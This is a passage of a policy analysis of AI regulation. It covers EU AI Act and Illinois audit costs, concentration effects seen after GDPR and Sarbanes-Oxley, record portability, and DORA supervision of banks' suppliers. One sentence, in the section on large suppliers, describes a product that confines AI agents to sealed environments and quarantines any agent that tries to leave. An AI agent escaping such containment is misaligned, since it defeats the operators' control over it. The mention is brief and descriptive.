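The Commission now concedes that it has no reliable calculations, because most of the Act has yet to apply. It also expects costs to be higher while the technical standards are missing. To find out how much higher, it surveyed companies that had promised to follow parts of the Act early. Of those that answered, 20% expected an increase of more than 80%, 13.33% expected 50% to 80%, 26.67% expected 20% to 50%, and the rest gave no figure. The Commission derived an average increase of 34%, which one can reproduce from the middle of each range:

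0.20 × 80 + 0.133 × 65 + 0.267 × 35 ≈ 34.

The 34% average treats the 40% who gave no figure as if they expected no increase. The average among those who gave a figure is 34 / 0.6 ≈ 57%. The survey had 44 respondents, but percentages such as 13.33% are possible only if 15 or 30 of them answered this question. The Commission used these few answers to calculate that postponing the high-risk rules would save businesses €68 million to €204 million a year. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) calls the Commission's savings estimates "overly simplistic and one-sided", which is a fair criticism of this one.

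Uncertainty about the law may be a bigger difficulty for small firms than money. When the Commission asked a panel of them about the AI Act, 30% named uncertainty about its scope and rules, and only 12% named a lack of resources. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) observes that small firms often lack the legal expertise to interpret the Act, and that software is now offered as a way to find out what they must do. Clear official guidance would serve the same purpose, and the Commission would have to write it only once.

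### The price of an American audit

Financial auditing offers a rough guide to what the Illinois audits might cost. One member of a company's audit committee told the GAO that the time auditors spent testing controls had risen from 3,000 hours in 2012 to 8,000 in 2024, and the fee from about $900,000 to $3 million. The later figures work out at $375 an hour. If six people spent four months examining a frontier developer, at 160 hours a month each, the audit would cost

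6 × 4 × 160 × $375 ≈ $1.4 million.

A $1.5 million audit is 0.3% of revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue. Specialists in frontier safety are scarce and could charge three times as much, which would raise the share to about 0.9%. Even the lower price exceeds the $1 million fine that Illinois can seek for a first violation, so a developer that cared only about the fine might find it cheaper to skip the audit.

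The three state laws share one core template, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes, so a developer pays most of the fixed cost of its safety framework only once.

### How the concentration index responds when a firm leaves

To measure whether such costs reduce competition, economists usually turn to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. With shares in percentages, as regulators normally write them, a monopoly scores 10,000 instead of 1, and four firms with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 give

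40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 3,000.

If the smallest firm closes and the others grow in proportion, their shares become 44.4, 33.3 and 22.2 per cent, and the index rises to about 3,580. If all its customers go to the market leader instead, the shares are 50, 30 and 20 per cent, and the index is 3,800. The index can also rise without any closures if customers move from small suppliers to large ones.

### Concentration after the EU's data protection law

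The best-studied precedent is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, which regulators could enforce from 25 May 2018. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) tracked more than 27,000 popular websites through that year. The researchers visited each site as if from France and recorded which outside companies it used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. The Marketing Science Institute and a programme at George Mason University supported the work.

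A week after enforcement began, the average website used about 15% fewer of these vendors, and the concentration index had risen by 17%, from 146 to 171. By the end of 2018, both had returned to about their old levels. But in advertising, the largest category, the index rose by 25% in the first week and was still 6% above its old level at the end of the year.

Small vendors lost ground because their customers dropped them, which could have happened even if no vendor found compliance too expensive. Websites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's, and kept only one, kept Google's in 99% of cases. Concentration fell slightly among vendors other than Google and Facebook. Websites may have preferred the large companies because their products were better or because they seemed legally safer, but the data are not enough to separate these reasons.

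It is also unclear why the effect faded. Regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have gone back to their old vendors once they saw that nobody was enforcing the law. If so, a strictly enforced law could have a more lasting effect. Vendor use had also been growing for years before 2018, which makes the later figures harder to attribute to the GDPR.

Other studies mostly reach similar conclusions. According to an abstract reproduced by PYMNTS, Batikas, Bechtold, Kretschmer and Peukert followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and found that concentration rose, with Google gaining share while most vendors lost it. ITPro's *GDPR “slowing innovation” in the Android app market, research claims* reports on a study of 4.1 million apps from 2016 to 2019. The study attributes the disappearance of about a third of those apps, and a 47% fall in new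 ones, to the GDPR. App counts are weak evidence about market shares, since many of the apps that disappeared may have had hardly any users, but the fall in new entrants is worrying.

Yang and Liu (2025) found a contrary result for social media. In *Data rule hanging over platform competition*, they compared the EU with an artificial control group built from other markets and concluded that the GDPR reduced concentration between 2015 and 2020, with very little effect afterwards. That period begins three years before the GDPR was enforced, so part of the fall must have another cause or reflect companies preparing early.

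Yun's (2024) review, *A Report Card on the Impact of Europe's Privacy Regulation (GDPR)*, draws on 31 studies and finds less start-up activity, more concentration, and compliance costs that fall disproportionately on smaller firms. Johnson's (2023) review, *Economic research on privacy regulation*, also finds that most studies report harm to firms, but it is more cautious, stressing that some do not and that researchers struggle to find companies unaffected by the GDPR to use as a comparison.

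The comparison with AI is imperfect. Under the GDPR, each extra vendor that handles personal data adds to a website's legal risk, which gives the website a reason to use fewer. The AI Act gives employers no such reason to use fewer suppliers. But an employer worried about liability might still choose a hiring agent from a well-known developer over one from a 40-person firm, even if both have complete technical files.

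### Small listed companies after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act is closer to an audit mandate. Managers of listed companies must assess their own financial controls, and an outside auditor must check that assessment. Fox News reported in 2006 that an early study of the Act by the US Government Accountability Office had found that companies worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, compared with 13 cents at companies worth more than $1 billion. It also reported an early study by RAND, a research organisation, which had found that the higher costs led more small companies to leave the stock market.

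In response, Congress exempted companies with less than $75 million in publicly held shares from the auditor's check in 2010. In 2012 it allowed most newly listed companies to go without the check for up to five years. For its 2025 study, the GAO examined how audit fees changed between 2019 and 2023 at 98 companies that lost an exemption. Their fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year they lost it, and by $47,000 the year after. After allowing for revenue, companies subject to the check paid 19% more than exempt ones. The GAO warns that its sample does not represent all listed companies.

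The check used to cost more. A study cited by the GAO found that fees rose by over 50% when companies first became subject to the check between 2004 and 2007, compared with about 8% for companies already subject to it. In 2007 the accounting oversight board removed procedures it considered unnecessary. The first AI audits may be similarly expensive, especially if auditors have no standards to follow and test everything to protect themselves.

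Some companies also face costs well above the average. In a Thomson Reuters report on a House hearing in June 2025, Ho quotes Representative Ann Wagner, a critic of the rule, as saying that it can cost a small company more than $1 million a year. Her figure is several times the GAO's median, but one biotechnology company told the GAO that it expected to pay an extra $500,000 in fees and $400,000 in internal costs.

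Exemptions have drawbacks too. Studies that the GAO reviewed found that investors demanded a bigger discount on the shares of newly listed companies with lighter disclosure duties, probably because they knew less about those companies. In 2011, Securities and Exchange Commission staff considered relief for companies with $75 million to $250 million in publicly held shares, but found no specific evidence that the savings would justify the loss of investor protection (Claims Journal, 2011). A small AI vendor without an audit might likewise save the fee but have to lower its price to win cautious customers.

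### Do large developers back these rules to hinder rivals?

People who make this accusation often call it *regulatory capture*, meaning that companies bend regulation to serve themselves. They can point to OpenAI's and Anthropic's support for the Illinois and California audit laws. According to MLex, the two companies argued that more capable systems need new standards. They may believe this, but a company with a large compliance department would have reason to make the argument even if it didn't.

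Most of the industry opposed mandatory audits. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, attributes the removal of New York's audit requirement to months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry. It also describes a fierce lobbying campaign in Illinois that OpenAI and Anthropic did not join. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, complained that Illinois would make private firms reach "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, according to the Springfield Business Journal. If audits reliably protected large companies, more of those companies would presumably have asked for them.

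The main reply to the accusation that audits favour large developers is that small firms fall below the revenue threshold for the Illinois audit, as the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* reports. The companies that must pay for audits alongside OpenAI and Anthropic are rivals such as Google and Meta, which can easily afford them. OpenAI and Anthropic already let in outside evaluators, so a more plausible selfish motive is that they want their largest competitors to bear the same expense and embarrassment.

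The threshold does not remove every advantage for large developers. Under California's SB 813, a voluntary audit can help a company in court. A large developer can pay for an audit with a tiny share of its revenue, but a 40-person firm may be unable to afford one. Legislators can also lower a threshold. California's AB 1 proposes a threshold of $100 million in research spending, and a company at that level would spend 3% of its research budget on a $3 million compliance programme.

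Disclosure duties also have supporters outside the companies that might gain from them. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report for the free-market think tank AEI, John Bailey calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. A developer's motives for supporting a law do not determine its effects, since a company can support a useful rule for selfish reasons and even a well-meant rule can drive out small firms.

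The accusation that compliance costs favour large developers fits the EU's high-risk rules better, since they have no revenue threshold. Yet large companies have not simply welcomed European regulation. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* mentions that Meta withheld an advanced model from the EU, citing regulatory uncertainty. Meta could do without European customers for one product, whereas a European hiring vendor would have to close or move to avoid the rules.

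### Simplified forms for firms under 750 staff

The EU reduces the burden on smaller firms without exempting them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) requires the Commission to create a simplified form for the technical file, which notified bodies must accept. It also requires the quality management system (a provider's internal procedures for keeping its product compliant) to be proportionate to the provider's size. Small and medium-sized firms could already simplify their files. The new law extends this to "small mid-caps", which Steptoe, a law firm, defines as companies with fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. Legislators wanted to avoid a sudden jump in duties when a growing firm stops counting as medium-sized.

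In the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), officials accepted that compliance weighs disproportionately on firms in both groups. The relief they expected is small, however. They assumed that lighter documentation would cut an €8,000 expense by a quarter, saving each small mid-cap €2,000, and that 1,250 companies would benefit, for a total of €2.5 million a year. Even that total looks too high. The Commission counted 38,000 small mid-caps and assumed that 41% use AI, that a third of those develop it, and that a tenth of the developers have high-risk systems:

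38,000 × 0.41 × 1/3 × 0.10 ≈ 520.

The figure of 1,250 appears only if one leaves out the 41%. With 520 companies, the saving is about €1 million a year.

The 40-person vendor gains little from the extension because it already qualified as a small firm. A shorter form will save it some writing, but the vendor still has to test the agent on enough men and women to get a reliable result, and the new law expressly keeps the required "degree of rigour". ACT welcomed the simplified form but complained that the law gave developers of general-purpose models no similar relief and did not solve the shortage of notified bodies.

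Staff numbers are also an awkward measure of size for AI companies. A firm with 100 employees can sell an agent that screens millions of applicants, yet it may use the same simplified form as a firm that screens a few thousand if its turnover is modest. Legislators who want to protect applicants as well as small businesses could make the form depend partly on how many people the system affects.

### Costs that reach exempt firms through contracts

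Customers can still ask a legally exempt supplier for the same documents. Article 25(4) of the AI Act partly requires this, because the provider of a high-risk system must agree in writing with its suppliers what information, technical access and other help they will give. The duty covers suppliers of models, tools and components, but not those that publish tools under a free and open-source licence.

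Take a six-person company that sells the program that extracts text from CVs. It may have no high-risk product of its own, but 30 hiring vendors each need information from it. If each sends a different questionnaire that takes 40 hours to answer, then at €40 an hour, the labour cost the Commission uses, the company spends

30 × 40 × €40 = €48,000.

If all 30 customers accepted one standard file that took 100 hours to write and two hours to adapt for each customer, the work would take 160 hours and cost €6,400 at €40 an hour. In this case a uniform requirement is cheaper for a small supplier than 30 private ones. The saving depends on customers accepting the file, and a large customer used to its own questionnaire may refuse.

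American start-ups could face the same pressure. A bank that buys from a frontier developer with $50 million in revenue might demand an audit like the one Illinois requires of larger companies. At $1.4 million, that audit would take almost 3% of the start-up's revenue, about ten times the share that a developer at the legal threshold would pay. The start-up could instead offer an audit of only the product the bank is buying, which would cost less and might suit the bank better.

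## Whether customers and governments come to rely less on a few developers

An audit that costs a start-up almost 3% of its revenue may also win it customers who would otherwise have bought from a better-known company. A safety baseline could reduce dependence on a few developers by letting buyers compare suppliers' reports, rely on an auditor instead of the developer, keep their records when they leave, and get the information they need for their own compliance from any supplier. Current laws meet only some of the conditions for each of these. The same duties can also tie customers more closely to large suppliers. In finance, where EU rules of this kind have applied since January 2025, supervisors now know more about banks' dependence on a few technology companies, but they have not yet reported that this dependence has fallen.

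### When a report helps a lesser-known supplier

Suppose an employer can buy a CV-screening agent from a well-known company, or a similar one from the 40-person vendor for €20,000 a year less. An agent that discriminated would cost the employer €300,000 in claims and repeated recruitment. Without evidence about either product, the employer puts the yearly chance of this at 5% for the well-known agent and 15% for the other. The extra risk is worth

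(0.15 − 0.05) × €300,000 = €30,000 a year,

so the employer pays more for the familiar name. If the vendor's test report persuades the employer that the true figure is 8%, the extra risk falls to €9,000 and the cheaper agent becomes the better buy.

The result reverses if only the large company has a report. If an audit lowers the employer's estimate for the well-known agent to 2% while the estimate for the vendor's agent stays at 15%, the extra risk rises to €39,000. A rule that covers only large firms can therefore cause their small competitors to lose customers.

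Reports can help the vendor only if they measure the same thing in the same way and reach buyers before they sign. EU law does a poor job of getting reports to employers in time, because the technical file goes to the authorities. It does better for firms that build on another company's model. According to the Code of Practice's transparency chapter in AGORA, signatories must share documentation even with firms that only intend to build on a model, so the vendor can ask for a competing supplier's documents before committing. Those documents need not include test results, and the Code only encourages signatories to consider publishing any of them.

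Nobody appears to have measured whether such reports lead AI customers to switch to smaller suppliers. The closest evidence is discouraging, because websites that dropped one of two advertising platforms after the GDPR nearly always kept Google's. But those websites had no comparable reports to guide their choice, so this is a weak test of the argument.

### What an audit does for a small customer

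The argument for audits is mainly that smaller customers lack bargaining power. Soder and Oueslati (2025) point out in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* that carmakers can demand extensive certificates from their suppliers, whereas a European start-up usually has to "take it or leave it" when it builds on a large developer's model. A compulsory outside assessment would give the start-up evidence it could not negotiate for itself. It would also reduce repeated work. If 1,000 firms each spent $20,000 testing the same model, they would spend $20 million in total, while an audit of its developer might cost $1.4 million.

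Soder and Oueslati expect small developers to benefit too, because steady demand would bring more assessors into the market and lower their prices. Small developers have to hire cybersecurity and disinformation experts from outside, while large companies can employ their own. Prices could plausibly fall in the long run, but they could rise first if qualified assessors remain scarce. The paper is a position statement written to influence the EU's Code of Practice, and it contains no measurements. The final Code adopted something close to their proposal, though with broader exemptions.

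A customer gains from an audit only if it covers the risk the customer worries about. The hiring vendor wants to know whether its supplier's model is biased, but the Illinois audits will cover catastrophic risk. The Gujarat experiment and METR's disagreement with Anthropic suggest that when an audit does cover the right subject, an independent examiner reports things a company would not.

### Records a customer can take elsewhere

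An employer that stops using a hosted hiring agent may lose two years of scores and settings. If it has its own copy, it can run last year's applications through a competitor's agent and compare the results. The competitor's software must be able to read the records, so a common format matters as much as having a copy. The AI Act gives employers no express right to a copy of the logs the vendor controls. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud services to let departing customers export their data, though a provider may withhold data about its service's internal workings to protect trade secrets.

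Common technical protocols already make part of the move easier. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes the Model Context Protocol, which standardises how agents connect to tools and data, and the Agent2Agent Protocol, which standardises how agents communicate with each other. A vendor that connects its licence checker through the Model Context Protocol should not have to rebuild the connection for a new model. Neither protocol establishes who is legally responsible for what an agent does, so the vendor has to preserve its records of approvals and responsibility separately.

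Standard information from suppliers would make the legal side of switching easier. If every supplier fills in the same fields, the vendor can replace one supplier's part of its technical file with another's and leave the rest alone. This fails if the open-source exemption covers the new supplier's model. It is also too early for evidence, since the vendor's own duties begin only in December 2027. The survey in which 11% of business teams had changed model supplier within a year suggests that switching is rare, but it doesn't show how many more would switch if they had better records.

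### How the same duties could strengthen large suppliers

A company that must log its agents' actions will often buy the logging from a supplier it already uses. Blycha and colleagues list Microsoft's Entra Agent ID among the products that identify and manage agents, and describe a safety platform that Nvidia launched in September 2026. Nvidia's product confines each agent to a sealed environment and can quarantine one that tries to leave. A customer that adopts such products and later wants to switch suppliers has to replace its controls as well as its model or cloud service. A model's developer also has a conflict of interest if it runs the log that would expose the model's faults. Open-source logging tools avoid much of both problems, and a law could require any logging product to export complete records in a standard format.

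Auditors could become as concentrated as developers. The international ethics code for accountants requires safeguards when one listed client provides more than 15% of an audit firm's fees for two years running. An auditor that did only frontier safety work would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to stay below that level (1/7 ≈ 14%). Illinois will probably cover only about ten developers, which leaves room for one such auditor. Any others would need substantial income from other work, which favours large accounting firms over specialists. Besides rotation and pooled fees, Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms of engagement, so that a developer cannot shop for an auditor that accepts weaker ones.

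The UK's experience suggests that counting firms overstates the supply of independent assessors. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) estimates that 524 UK companies work in AI assurance, which means checking and vouching for AI systems, and that they added £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. Independent assessors make up a relatively small part of this market. The government describes the quality of their services as unclear, and the national accreditation service has not approved any of the bodies that issue the existing certificates of competence. Assessors also report trouble finding staff and getting information from the firms they examine.

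Standards can favour large firms without mentioning size. A rule requiring each developer to have a ten-person internal audit department would occupy 0.2% of the staff at a 5,000-person company and a quarter of the vendor's staff. A rule that someone other than the tester must check each result could achieve much the same with one person. The danger is greatest when standards describe what leading companies already do, as the Frontier Model Forum's guidance does. Some evidence comes from cybersecurity, where certifying a product under one widely used international scheme took six months to a year on average, and many firms in a 2021 survey had opted out because of the cost. The UK government cites this as a reason for caution about certifying the methods of AI assessors.

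A buyer may treat a supplier's clean audit as a reason to stop considering others. A purchasing manager who renews with an audited supplier can defend the decision if something goes wrong, even if a competitor has a safer product. A government that required audits from its suppliers would reinforce this habit unless it also accepted cheaper evidence from small suppliers.

### What EU law requires of banks

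The effects of these forces are easiest to see in finance. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms in the EU since January 2025. It places the duties on the customer, so a bank must secure the necessary rights in its contracts.

| Duty | What a bank must do | What the duty leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Register of suppliers | List its contracts for technology services in a standard form | Customers and the public do not see the register |
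| Audit and access rights | Have a contractual right to inspect suppliers of critical services, for itself, its auditor and its supervisor | Whether the bank has the skill to use the right |
| Exit plan | Plan and test how to move a critical service to another supplier or in-house | Whether a suitable alternative exists |
| Concentration assessment | Consider before signing whether a supplier would be hard to replace or already provides other critical services | The bank may accept the dependence |

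The standard form lets supervisors combine thousands of registers. The law firm Elvinger Hoss (2025) lists Implementing Regulation 2024/2956, which sets the templates, among DORA's supporting rules. Banks may also share the work of inspecting a supplier. Thirty banks that use the same cloud service can send one team and split the cost, and the supplier deals with one inspection instead of thirty. For critical services, a bank may use a supplier's certificates but may not rely on them alone over time, which helps prevent clean audits from going unquestioned.

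The rules on concentration are much less strict. Banks face no cap on how much they can rely on one supplier, and a choice that is sensible for each bank can be bad for banks as a group. Suppose supplier A has a 1% chance of a serious outage each year and supplier B has a 2% chance. If all 100 banks choose A, there is a 1% chance each year that they all have a serious outage at once. If half choose B, and the two suppliers fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same year is 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.02%. But 50 banks would then have a less reliable supplier, and no bank would choose B based on its own assessment.

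DORA therefore also lets the three European financial supervisory authorities oversee "critical" suppliers directly. The authorities collected the registers in April and May 2025, according to Banco de España's *Supervision of critical ICT third-party providers*, and used them to choose 19 companies. The criteria in Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) include how much damage a supplier's failure would do and how heavily firms rely on it. ESMA, the EU's securities markets authority, also lists how easily another supplier could replace it.

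Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft are on the list, but OpenAI and Anthropic are not. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December expected specialist AI developers to meet the criteria in future, and that some AI companies had expressed interest in joining the framework. The officials gave no timetable. An overseer can demand information, inspect a supplier and make recommendations, with financial penalties in some circumstances. Banks remain responsible for their own risks, including risks from developers whose models they use only through another company's software.

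### What supervisors have found since January 2025

The best figures on how easily banks could leave their suppliers are from the end of 2023, just before DORA. They were collected by the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area. The ECB's *Outsourcing trends in the banking sector* (2025) reports that 82% of critical outsourced functions would be difficult or impossible to move to another supplier, up from 80% a year earlier. Banks would also find it difficult or impossible to bring 95% of those functions back in-house. So for about 78% of critical outsourced functions (0.82 × 0.95), neither option was easy. Half of the spending went to 30 suppliers, and contracts had four subcontractors on average, which makes it hard for a bank to know whom it depends on.

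DORA has since produced a new kind of evidence. The European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026) counts 3,383 major technology incidents, and about 980 of them (29%) began with a failure at another organisation. That share somewhat overstates the role of technology suppliers, because it includes failures at other financial firms and public infrastructure. One failure at a supplier shared by many small banks can also produce dozens of entries. Most incidents did little harm, and almost 60% affected fewer than 1,000 customers.

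The first year's data were also rough. The authorities left out about 15% of reported incidents because no final report had arrived by the cut-off date, and some firms had typed dates into fields meant for sums of money. AI regulators should expect similar problems in the first year of any common reporting form. The authorities plan to introduce automatic checks, and to link incident reports to the supplier registers so that they can trace failures to particular critical suppliers. An AI regulator could not do this with incident reports alone, because it would not know which other customers used the same model.

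Banks' dependence on a few suppliers has not visibly fallen. In November 2025, ten months after DORA began, the ECB was still warning about banks' reliance on a handful of cloud companies for functions that are difficult or impossible to replace. A year later it again found much of banks' technology outsourcing concentrated in a few large suppliers outside the EU (EconoTimes, *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks*). It also found deficiencies at 92% of lenders, though these concern technology and cybersecurity as a whole, not only suppliers (Walker, 2026, *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*). In October 2026 the European Banking Authority issued new guidelines to help large banks cope if an important supplier fails (Hodge, 2026, *EU banking regulator issues new TPRM guidelines for large banks, FS firms*).

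It is too early to conclude that DORA has failed, because banks sign technology contracts for several years and the rules have applied for less than two. Less concentration is also not always safer, since the ECB notes that large suppliers may have early access to advanced AI models and the expertise to defend their clients with them. But the experience so far suggests that registers and audit rights work mainly by informing supervisors, and that customers switch suppliers only if they have an adequate alternative.

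Alternatives may be scarcer for AI than for cloud services. In the speech *Technology is neutral, governance is not*, ECB supervisor Machado (2026) says that more than 85% of large banks use AI and that generative AI often comes from a small number of suppliers. He wants banks to rely less on cloud companies' proprietary technology and to test their fallback options. The consultancy iason reads the ECB's cloud guidance the same way. The ECB reported in November 2025 that some banks had responded by choosing EU-based AI suppliers and arranging back-ups, but it did not say how many. According to Raconteur, a group convened by the Bank of England traced concentration to underlying characteristics of AI. If the main cause is the cost of training a leading model, disclosure rules will not remove it.

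### States without a frontier developer

The right to audit a foreign model doesn't include the right to use it. In May 2026, the ECB called in banks to discuss the hacking risks from advanced models, chiefly Anthropic's Mythos. ActuIA's *AI & Banks* reports that talks on giving European banks access to Mythos had stalled. Selected organisations were using the model to find flaws in their software, but European banks had the same flaws and no access. DORA gave their supervisors no power to obtain access for them, and even after a complete audit of Mythos, the banks would still have needed Anthropic's permission to use it. In June, Anthropic announced a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

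Inspection rights help a government judge what its hospitals and ministries buy. The EU can insist on them because few developers want to lose its market, but a country of five million people has much less leverage. It could act jointly with other countries. If 20 governments split the cost of a $1.4 million audit, each would pay $70,000, and each could add its own tests, such as whether a model's safeguards work in its national language. The governments would also have to agree on the auditor and on who may read the confidential findings. A cheaper option is to read the redacted reports that Illinois will make developers publish, although Illinois's legislators will have decided what those audits examine.

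Financial supervisors have begun to cooperate in this way. According to Business Quarter, European authorities and their British counterparts signed an agreement in January 2026 on overseeing critical suppliers. Britain has its own list, and *UK names Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle 'critical'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that oversight of those four companies began on 13 July. The reach of such powers is uncertain when the supplier is foreign. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) notes that some companies on the EU list are European subsidiaries, so regulators may have limited control over the American parents that run the cloud services.

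Some governments are trying to build local expertise. Britain plans to spend £11 million on new methods of AI assurance. It also plans to develop a profession of AI assessors, because it judged the market too immature to accredit whole firms. This could give British officials a second opinion on an American model. It would also create exports, which is one reason for the plan. But without the developer's permission or a legal right to see inside the model, even a skilled assessor can test only what any customer can.

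Reducing dependence on supply takes other policies, such as buying from more countries, keeping a downloaded copy of an open model or paying for domestic computing power. Mitratech, a software vendor, describes in *What the First DORA Incident Report Establishes About Concentration Risk* a package that the European Commission proposed in June 2026 to reduce reliance on foreign cloud, chip and software companies, and warns that it will take years. Chinese models offer a quicker alternative to American ones, but Constantin (2026) reports in *US and European regulators question banks about AI agents and cyber risks* that banking regulators in the United States and Europe have been questioning banks about them. Documentation and audits could widen the choice here, because a government that can examine a Chinese model properly might approve it for some uses instead of having to ban it or rely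 on the developer's claims.

### The CV-screening firm changes its model supplier

Suppose the vendor pays €240,000 a year for its model and a competing supplier offers the same service for €60,000 less. Switching takes 500 hours of work if the vendor has kept its test applications, past results and instructions. At €40 an hour, that costs €20,000, which the vendor recovers in four months. If it has to rebuild the tests first, switching takes 1,500 hours and costs €60,000, which it recovers in a year. By then the new supplier may be retiring the model. The best time to switch is when the old supplier retires its own model, because the vendor must then repeat its tests whichever supplier it chooses.

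The vendor first asks the new supplier for its documentation and checks whether the model's intended uses include hiring. It then runs its old test set of 1,000 men and 1,000 women through the agent with the new model. The agent still passes 300 men, but the number of women it passes has dropped from 279 to 262. The ratio of the women's pass rate to the men's has therefore fallen from 0.93 to 0.87.

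If the vendor has kept only the totals, it cannot tell whether the difference of 17 women is due to chance, because the difference is smaller than its standard error, which is about 20 if one treats the two results as separate samples. With individual results, the vendor might find that the two versions disagree about 65 women, 41 of whom passed only with the old model and 24 only with the new one. If the versions were equally favourable to women, these disagreements would split roughly evenly, and the standard error of the difference would be √65 ≈ 8. A difference of 17 is about twice that, so the new model probably does score women lower. The vendor can then read those 65 applications, adjust its instructions and test again on new ones before any real applicant is affected.

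It could not have done this if it had kept the results only on the old supplier's platform or deleted them after the legal minimum of six months. It must also warn its 200 employers that if the new model's scores are three points lower on average, a cut-off of 70 will reject people who would have passed before.

In this example, good records make the vendor far less dependent on one supplier, but they don't give it more suppliers to choose from. If it moves from one of the three largest developers to another, those three keep the same combined share of the market.

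### The effect on each kind of dependence

The measured evidence is strongest on whether these requirements would reduce reliance on developers' word, though it comes from audits of pollution and company accounts. Applying it to AI assumes that auditors can measure what matters, and it is doubtful that they can measure whether a catastrophe is unlikely enough.

**Market concentration.** There are arguments that a baseline would reduce concentration and arguments that it would increase it, but evidence from other regulations gives little reason to expect a reduction. Concentration among websites' suppliers rose for a time after the GDPR, and supervisors have reported no fall in concentration among banks' suppliers under DORA. A baseline is unlikely to weaken the position of the leading model developers, which depends on money and computing power. It might do more to increase competition among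 firms like the hiring vendor, provided that buyers can read comparable reports and small firms can afford to write them.

The argument that portable records make it easier to change AI supplier is convincing in theory, but nobody seems to have measured their effect on customers. The exit plans required by DORA, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, are the closest thing to a real test. If the share of critical functions that banks report as hard to move later falls well below 82%, that would be the first good evidence that rules of this kind make it easier to leave a supplier.
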